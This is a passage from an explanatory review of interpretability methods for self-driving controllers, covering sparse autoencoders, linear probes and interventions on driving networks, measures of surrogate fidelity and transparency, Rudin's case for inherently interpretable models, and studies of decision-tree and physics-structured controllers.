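This result is weaker evidence that the researchers had understood a fault. They chose feature 177 for its effect on the scores, and they don't say what it represents. The car also made less progress, and a more cautious car will usually collide less and stay on the road more. Suppressing any feature that favours long, fast trajectories might have had a similar effect. Removing three other influential features for comparison would help settle this.

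The autoencoder itself complicates the comparison, since one version reached 0.552 with nothing suppressed. There is a way around this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, intervenes on a transcoder by adding only the effect of the change,

D(z′ − z),

where z is the original code and z′ the altered one. With nothing suppressed, this adds zero and leaves the network exactly as it was. Applied to GTRS, it would start from the original 0.524, and any difference would come from the suppressed features.

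Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as improved closed-loop behaviour, though their introduction calls NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark. Gagvani and colleagues ran only open-loop tests. Neither study shows how a car would behave if it kept driving after an engineer changed a feature.

### Who was first?

Motzkus and Bernhard say they know of no other concept-based method for the internal activity of end-to-end driving models. Gagvani and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to apply sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving, though their paper came out three months after Motzkus and Bernhard's. Neither paper cites *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024), which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025 and had already used sparse autoencoders on networks for self-driving cars. Those networks forecast how road users will move and don't choose the car's own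 trajectory, so *Words in Motion* doesn't contradict Motzkus and Bernhard's narrower claim.

Taş and Wagner looked for a direction in the model's activity that would raise or lower the forecast speed. They took the differences between the activity for fast and slow road users and extracted the main direction these differences had in common. Adding a multiple of this "control vector" to the activity changes the forecast speed. They also computed the vector from the codes of a 128-unit sparse autoencoder and translated the result back. This made the response slightly more linear, with a straight line explaining 98.4% of the variation in speed changes, compared with 96.9% without the autoencoder. A setting of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%.

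They then tested the vector on recordings whose future speeds they had artificially halved. Without the vector, the best of one network's six forecasts per road user was off by 3.27 metres on average. With the vector at −50, the error fell to 1.17 metres. This setting suited the test unusually well because the researchers knew how much slower the traffic would be. But settings of −30 and −70 also cut the error to below 2 metres, so a rough guess would have helped too.

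### Reading predictions with linear probes

Before computing the vectors, Taş and Wagner used linear probes to check that the networks represented speed in a usable form. A linear probe starts from a quantity the engineer has chosen, while a sparse autoencoder leaves her to find out what its features mean. For a layer's activity h, the probe computes a score for each possible answer l,

w_l · h + b_l,

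and picks the highest. Only the probe learns, and the driving network stays frozen. The probe has to be simple, because a deep one could work out the answer from information that the network had never put together.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues asked whether driving networks predict where other vehicles will go. They tested one network trained to imitate recorded drivers, one trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART, an existing network that predicts the movements of several vehicles. All three receive positions, speeds and road maps instead of camera images.

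The probes predicted which of 64 squares in a grid around the car a vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. Each square was 12.5 metres wide. One set of probes predicted the positions of other vehicles, and another predicted the car's own position, which Jeon and colleagues treat as its plan. They also trained probes on the raw inputs, because a vehicle's position and speed already reveal much about where it is going. Only the improvement over these probes can be credited to the network.

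In the imitation network, the probes for the car's own position scored above 50% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while those for other vehicles stayed below 10%. With the largest training set, the latter beat the raw-input probes by 6 percentage points at one second but by less than 2 at four seconds. So the network represents its own plan fairly clearly but other vehicles' futures only weakly. F1 here weights rare and common squares equally, so the scores look lower than plain accuracy would.

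Before collisions, the imitation network's probes began to concentrate on the area close to the car only in the last second, which is too late to avoid a crash. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that there was little data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks detect the dangerous vehicle too late. But the way the sample was selected favours this result, because a network that detects a vehicle early may well avoid the collision, and the episode is then left out of the analysis. Comparing crashes with narrow escapes would be fairer.

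### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it. If one unit encodes the distance to the car behind and the next layer multiplies that unit's output by zero, a probe could read the distance perfectly even though the unit has no effect on how the car drives. A linear probe can also miss information that is present, because the network may encode it in a form that a linear model can't read.

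A sparse feature can be active without supporting the planner's decision. In one of Motzkus and Bernhard's scenes, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was strongly active while the planner chose to go straight. The feature indicated that a left turn was possible, but it counted against the chosen trajectory. A list of active features would have suggested that the markings were a reason for going straight.

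Jeon and colleagues therefore intervened in an early layer, adding the probe's weights for a different future square to another vehicle's features. This should move the network's prediction for that vehicle to the new square. They let the later layers run as usual and used the second set of probes to read the car's plan. In some scenes they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

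| Network | Plan adapted to a conflict | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plan changed as intended in a little over 60% of cases, which supports the claim that these networks use their predictions about other vehicles. The imitation network successfully changed its route in 20 of 23 cases, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where that was the right response. The claim that correcting a prediction improves the plan rests on only 34 cases, 20 of which succeeded.

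The "plan" in this experiment is also only the second probe's output. If that probe relies on information that the final layers don't use, the decoded plan could change without changing how the car steers. Jeon and colleagues used a closed-loop simulator for other tests, so they could also have let the altered network drive in it and counted the collisions.

An intervention also needs a control, because adding any large vector to a layer may disturb the plan. In a few published examples, Jeon and colleagues moved the other vehicle to a random square instead of the correct one. The car's plan then stayed the same, pointed to the wrong destination or began to zigzag. Repeating this in every scene, with changes of equal size, would show how much of the 60% depends on the content of the prediction.

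## The trade-off between fidelity and transparency

A surrogate with more parts can usually copy a deep network more closely, but it gives people more to read. How much fidelity an engineer loses by choosing a readable model depends partly on how she measures fidelity and transparency.

### Measures of fidelity

If the network chooses from a list of actions, the simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of test states in which the surrogate chooses the same action. The result depends heavily on the choice of test states. Dahlin and colleagues also copied a network that balances a pole on a cart, and measured agreement on a grid of cart positions, pole angles and speeds. Every game starts with the pole almost upright, so a good controller rarely visits most of that grid. For their soft trees, agreement had no obvious connection with how well the trees balanced the pole, and Dahlin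 and colleagues suspect the unvisited states are the reason.

For a steering angle, the engineer can use explained variance, on which the slightly biased lane-keeping student scored 0.99. Some papers report the remainder, the fraction of variance unexplained.

Both of these are open-loop measures. For a closed-loop difference, Dahlin and colleagues compare the total rewards V and V′ that the network and the surrogate earn from the same starting states:

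√(mean of (V − V′)²) / (largest |V′|).

One controller might overtake a lorry while the other stays behind it, and both might earn the same reward, so a reward difference of zero doesn't prove that the two drive alike. For a car, comparing their paths and the places where each one fails is more informative.

The engineer measures agreement in rare situations by sorting the test states into groups, such as cyclists, red lights and snow, and computing the agreement for each group.

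The last measure is the response to interventions. If editing an input changes the network's output by Δf and the surrogate's by Δg, one possible score is

1 − (mean of (Δf − Δg)²) / (mean of Δf²).

It equals 1 if the surrogate always reacts as the network does, and 0 if the surrogate never reacts. It can be negative if the surrogate reacts in the wrong direction.

Dahlin and colleagues also cite a 1995 proposal to check consistency by retraining the network and seeing whether the extracted rules stay the same. If they change, an explanation of the original network may not apply to the retrained one, even if both drive equally well.

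### Measures of transparency

Researchers mostly measure transparency by counting things such as a model's parameters, the rules or leaves of a tree, or the units active at once in a sparse code, but each count leaves something out. A linear model of PilotNet's input would need 200 × 66 × 3 = 39,600 weights but no rules. A tree of depth 20 can have a million leaves, but each decision passes through at most 20 tests. An accident investigator tracing one decision has to read only those tests, while an engineer who wants to know everything the car might do has to read the whole tree.

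A more direct way is to show people the model and ask them to predict its output for new inputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) argues that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. Researchers can change how many inputs a model has or whether people see its weights, and then measure what people do with the model. Besides predicting the model's output, people may need to follow it when it is right and notice when it is wrong, and a model could help with one of these tasks but not the others.

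### Plotting one against the other

An engineer can plot each surrogate as a point, with its size on the horizontal axis and its fidelity on the vertical axis. Suppose she has fitted four trees to the same controller, with 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves, and they agree with the controller on 82%, 91%, 89% and 97% of test states respectively. The tree with 16 leaves is larger and less faithful than the one with 8, so she can discard it. The other three lie on the Pareto frontier, which contains every model that no other model beats on both measures. Going from 4 leaves to 8 raises fidelity by nine percentage points, while going from 8 to 32 adds 24 leaves and raises it by only six.

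The frontier describes only the surrogates she has tried. A better way of fitting trees could raise every point on it. A different measure could also change the order, since the tree with 32 leaves might have the lowest agreement in scenes with cyclists.

### What 99% agreement can hide

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, and a surrogate with 99% agreement differs from it on 360 of them. If the disagreements are spread out evenly, one occurs every ten seconds and lasts a tenth of a second. A car barely changes course in that time, so the disagreements may do little harm. But all 360 could fall within the same 36 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 720 metres.

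If dangerous situations make up a share p of the driving, the overall agreement is

(1 − p) × (agreement in ordinary situations) + p × (agreement in dangerous ones).

If dangerous situations make up 1% of the driving, a surrogate that matches the controller in every ordinary situation but in no dangerous one has an overall fidelity of 99%. To guarantee 90% agreement in the dangerous situations, overall fidelity alone would have to be at least 99.9%. If those situations make up only 0.01% of the driving, it would have to be at least 99.999%.

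It is therefore better to test rare situations separately, but this takes many examples. If the surrogate agrees with the network in all of n independent cases, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 1%, she needs about 300 encounters with cyclists without a disagreement. Three hundred frames of the same cyclist aren't enough, because they are nearly the same case.

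### Equal agreement, different reasons

Two surrogates can agree with a network equally often and still give different reasons for its decisions. Suppose a network slows a car down before bends, and an engineer has 1,000 recorded frames:

| What the frame shows | Frames | Network slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend and warning sign | 200 | 200 |
| Sharp bend only | 30 | 15 |
| Warning sign only | 30 | 15 |
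| Neither | 740 | 0 |

One surrogate slows down for every sharp bend. It is wrong in 15 of the frames that show only a bend and 15 of those that show only a sign, so its agreement is 97%. The other slows down for every warning sign and is also wrong in 30 frames. An engineer who fitted only one would see 97% agreement and have no reason to doubt it.

She can separate the two by editing the sign out of the first 200 frames. If the network still slows down in 180 of them, the bend surrogate agrees with it on 90% of the edited frames and the sign surrogate on 10%. The network may well use both cues, but the bend matters much more in these scenes.

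### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that nobody should rely on surrogates as explanations when a mistake could seriously harm people. An explanation, in her sense, is a second model that reproduces most of what the original does. If it reproduced everything, people could use it in place of the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who doesn't know when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the network. Rudin concludes that high-stakes systems should use transparent models from the start, since their descriptions are always faithful to what they compute.

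Rudin also gives a real example of the problem with the bend and the sign. COMPAS is a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race can match a program that doesn't. Rudin says it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond those correlations. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

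Her argument is weaker when applied to a car. An engineer who has both the controller and the surrogate can run them on the same frame, see immediately whether their outputs differ, and ignore the explanation for the 10% of frames where they do. But the engineer can't see whether the surrogate reaches its output for the same reasons as the controller in the other 90%, so that part of her argument still holds.

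An explanation can also be correct without describing enough of a network's behaviour to replace the network. Pomerleau found that ALVINN drove about as well with a constant range image as with a real one. This finding correctly describes one part of the network's behaviour. Rudin's argument that an incomplete explanation is wrong applies only to explanations meant to cover every case.

Her alternative also depends on her claim that a necessary conflict between accuracy and transparency is a "myth". She makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team correct errors in the data, which significantly improved the predictions. Rudin also reports that a model with three rules, using only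 age and the number of past crimes, is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors.

### Trees that learn to drive without a teacher

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu et al., 2022) applies Rudin's alternative to driving tasks. Its Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT) learns by reinforcement learning instead of copying a network. Like an ordinary decision tree, it tests one measurement at each node, but each leaf holds a short linear formula, such as "steering = 0.4 × heading error + 0.1", so the steering can change smoothly without hundreds of leaves.

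Trees are hard to train by small adjustments, because moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change the output. Earlier researchers therefore trained soft trees and made them readable afterwards by keeping only the largest weight in each node. This can reverse a node's decision. Suppose a node branches left if 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive, and the measurements are x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 3. The full sum is 2.4, so the node branches left. With only the largest weight, the sum is 2x₁ − 1 = −0.6, so the node branches right.

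An ICCT uses the simple one-measurement tests throughout training. The training program uses the slopes of the soft version only to decide how to adjust the weights. The tree an engineer reads afterwards is therefore exactly the one that was trained to drive.

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, compared several sizes of ICCT with other controllers. In one task, a simulated car has to stay in a curving lane, and the controller receives 12 measurements such as its sideways position, heading and speed. The scores are averages over five training runs:

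| Lane-keeping controller | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree copied from the large network | 766 | −359 |
| Tree copied from it with DAgger | 46 | 395 |
| ICCT, fixed steering angle in each leaf | 61 | 374 |
| ICCT, one measurement in each leaf | 93 | 438 |
| ICCT, two measurements in each leaf | 125 | 459 |
| ICCT, all 12 measurements in each leaf | 253 | 477 |
| Small neural network | 127 | 475 |
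| Large neural network | 69,377 | 478 |

The ICCT that uses all 12 measurements scores about the same as the large network, but each of its leaf formulas has 12 terms, and Rudin cites five to nine items as the most people can handle at once. The versions with two measurements and one measurement per leaf are easier to read, but they score about 4% and 8% less than the large network, respectively.

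The table also shows that parameter counts are an unreliable measure of transparency. The small neural network has almost as few parameters as the tree with two measurements per leaf and drives better, so by that measure it would be the better choice, but few people could follow how it works. Paleja and colleagues also count parameters differently for the DAgger tree and the ICCT with fixed angles, using two numbers per node for one and three for the other, although both have 16 leaves and the same form.

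The ICCT paper reports that ICCTs match or outperform other methods "by up to 33%" in driving and have 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. The 33% comes from a task in which one car has to smooth the traffic on a multi-lane ring road. The three neural networks scored 646, 1,240 and 1,012. The best ICCT scored 1,281, which is 33% above their average of 966 but only 3% above the best of them. That network has 3,266 parameters, about 12 to 23 times as many as the ICCTs with one to three measurements per leaf. The factor of 300 to 600 comes from the largest network, which did worse.

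The comparison still supports Rudin's view, because a readable tree only has to match a neural network to show that transparency does not reduce performance in that task. In another task, on a figure-eight road, the large network scored 1,104 and the best ICCT scored 1,089. The DAgger tree, with 46 parameters, scored 1,114.

Paleja and colleagues also built a simulation of a stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, where the car has to join, cross several lanes and leave at the last exit. The controller receives 19 measurements, mostly distances and speeds of nearby vehicles. An ICCT with four leaves and 49 parameters scored 911, compared with 897 to 907 for three neural networks. It had no collisions and made no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. One of the neural networks also made no unsafe lane changes, while the other four sizes of ICCT made between 7 and 30. The results show that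 a small tree can do this task, but ten drives and a choice among five trees are not enough to show that trees are safer than neural networks.

In one study, 34 people received a model and a set of inputs and had to work out the resulting acceleration and lane change. They were more accurate with a tree than with a neural network (p < 0.05). They also finished faster and rated the tree as more interpretable (both p < 0.001). Neither turning the tree into a written paragraph nor adding a picture of the traffic made a significant difference.

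This is good evidence that people can predict what these trees will do. The result is unsurprising, since working out a neural network's output by hand takes a lot of arithmetic. But nobody in the study had to find a fault in a model, which is what an engineer would want the tree for.

### Steering a race car with built-in physics

A model can also be transparent because its structure follows known physics. *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars* (Piccinini, Mungiello and colleagues, 2025) presents such a network for a full-size driverless race car. A separate planner chooses the trajectory, and the network computes the steering angle needed to follow it. Its inputs are the planned speed, sideways acceleration and forward acceleration at ten moments over the next 0.45 seconds.

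At a speed v and a sideways acceleration a, a car with wheelbase L needs a steering angle of about

aL/v²

if its tyres don't slip sideways. For a car with a 3-metre wheelbase at 50 metres per second and a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, that is 0.024 radians, or 1.4 degrees. Real tyres do slip, so the car needs a little more or less. The network keeps the formula fixed and learns only the correction. It uses 15 small correction formulas, each for a different range of accelerations, and blends them. Some of the corrections also depend on speed, because recordings from the car showed that its steering behaviour changes as it goes faster.

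Piccinini and colleagues trained the network on one lap of the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi and tested it on a second lap, driven faster and on different tyres. They compared the network with the steering program of the team that won the 2024 race there, and with a general neural network of similar size. The table gives the typical difference (root mean square) for each from the steering angle measured on the car.

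| Steering model | Trained on the full lap | Trained on one section of the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-structured network | 0.103° | 0.097° |
| General neural network | 0.217° | 0.327° |
| Winning team's program | 0.259° | – |

After training on the full lap, the physics-structured network left 0.16% of the variance on the second lap unexplained, compared with 1.0% for the general network. The advantage was larger with less training data, which makes sense because the general network has to learn from examples what is already built into the structured one. When Piccinini and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points, the structured network's error was almost the same each time, while the general network's varied a lot.

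Here, too, the more transparent model was more accurate. But the general network had only one hidden layer, so the result doesn't show that the structured network would match a deep one. The researchers also used the second lap to choose the network's size and to decide when to stop training, which probably makes its errors look slightly too small. They tested it only on recorded laps and had not yet let it steer the car.

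The network is also only partly transparent. Of its roughly 160 parameters, 90 blend values over time and have no simple physical meaning. Nobody has tested how well people can predict its behaviour.

### What changes with camera images

Both examples support Rudin's claim about data with meaningful features. The trees receive quantities such as the distance to the car ahead, and the steering network receives planned speeds and accelerations. In both cases another program has already turned sensor readings into these numbers.

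In a camera image, by contrast, a single pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show a lane line in one frame and a lorry in the next, so an engineer can learn almost nothing from a rule about its brightness. Dahlin and colleagues' pixel trees needed 16 to 20 levels just to drive a few familiar tracks in a simple game. The most readable camera controllers, such as ALVINN with its five hidden units and Ross and colleagues' linear model for a racing game, only had to follow a road or track without traffic. No transparent controller appears to have matched a deep network at driving from camera images in ordinary traffic.

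Rudin believes that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy. She has not yet met a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, but the fields she names are healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, not driving. The evidence from concept bottlenecks is mixed, since they lost accuracy on birds but not on X-rays.

A partial solution is to use a deep network for perception and a transparent model for the decision. An engineer could then see that the car braked because the gap was 12 metres, but not how the perception network arrived at 12 metres. She may not need to know, because she can check the gap with a laser range finder. A steering decision is harder to check against a measurement, since several decisions may be acceptable in the same situation. If only one part of the controller can be transparent, this is a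 good reason to make it the decision model.

A list of measurements also leaves things out. If it has no entry for cyclists, the controller can't brake for them, as happened with the planner behind CW-Net. But if the model is transparent, anyone who reads the list can see what is missing. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, which ignores how serious the current crime is. Many judges may not know this, but they could easily see it if the model were transparent.

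### Do simple models help people catch mistakes?

Even if a controller is completely readable, people may not notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and for each version some people saw the weights while others saw only the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment in the test, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

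In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The model priced the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct this mistake than people who couldn't.

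The second experiment repeated the first with lower prices and gave similar results. In both, people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group, including those who saw no weights. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also received a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights had probably distracted people from the unusual numbers of rooms.

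*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also reports a mixed result. The simplest explanation method, based on a linear model, helped people most, but the number of features in an explanation had no detectable effect on whether people could identify the more accurate model.

The ICCT study measured only how well people could predict the model, but in the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted a model were not the best at catching its mistakes. A safety driver who has memorised a four-leaf tree might concentrate on its rules and overlook an unusual vehicle that the rules don't cover.

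The comparison is limited because the participants were members of the public making quick estimates, which is closer to a safety driver's task than to that of an engineer with weeks to study a model. Laflamme and colleagues, by contrast, had no time limit when they found the odd 5th-gear entry by reading a table of 30 entries.

Recent driving studies have tested other kinds of explanation. CW-Net's concepts improved people's predictions of a real car's behaviour in the 2026 study, and Vamshi and Yang's example images helped people anticipate failures in a racing game. Neither experiment compared simple and complex versions of the same controller, so they don't show whether simplicity helped. To test this, researchers could give safety drivers identical cars, some with a display showing a small decision tree and some with a blank display, and count how many drivers take over in time when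 the car is about to make a mistake. The fourth apartment experiment also suggests adding a warning whenever the car's measurements are unlike those in its training data.

### When the trade-off is real

An engineer who finds that a readable surrogate is unfaithful should first check whether it was fitted badly. In the lane-keeping task, someone who copied the large network only without DAgger might have concluded that trees are too simple for the task, but a much smaller tree fitted with DAgger did well. The soft trees are an even clearer example, because their score fell from 465 to −43,526 when the researchers made them readable after training, while ICCTs with equally simple tests kept the car in its lane. The method was at fault in both cases. It also made a difference in Pong, where VIPER matched DAgger's score with much smaller trees.

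The trade-off is more likely to be real if careful fitting has stopped helping and the only way to improve the surrogate is to make it larger. The gear-shift policies are an example, since only trees much deeper than the readable one matched their networks reliably. Paleja and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game about landing a spacecraft. With eight leaves, an ICCT scored 190 with one measurement per leaf, 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight. (Sparse autoencoders face the same kind of choice between a short list of active units and an accurate reconstruction.)

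Whether such a loss matters depends on the purpose. A score of 200 counts as a successful landing, so two measurements per leaf are enough for someone who only needs the spacecraft to land safely. An investigator who needs to know exactly why the original network fired an engine at a particular moment can't accept the same loss.

Letting the readable model drive the car removes the trade-off between fidelity and transparency, because the 49-parameter motorway tree is then the controller itself. The engineer may instead lose driving performance, which she can measure in closed-loop tests. This works only for the parts she replaces, and the motorway tree would still need a perception system to supply its 19 measurements.

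The trade-off would also return if the car showed its passengers a one-sentence summary of the tree. Engineers would then have to check how often the summary gives the right reason.
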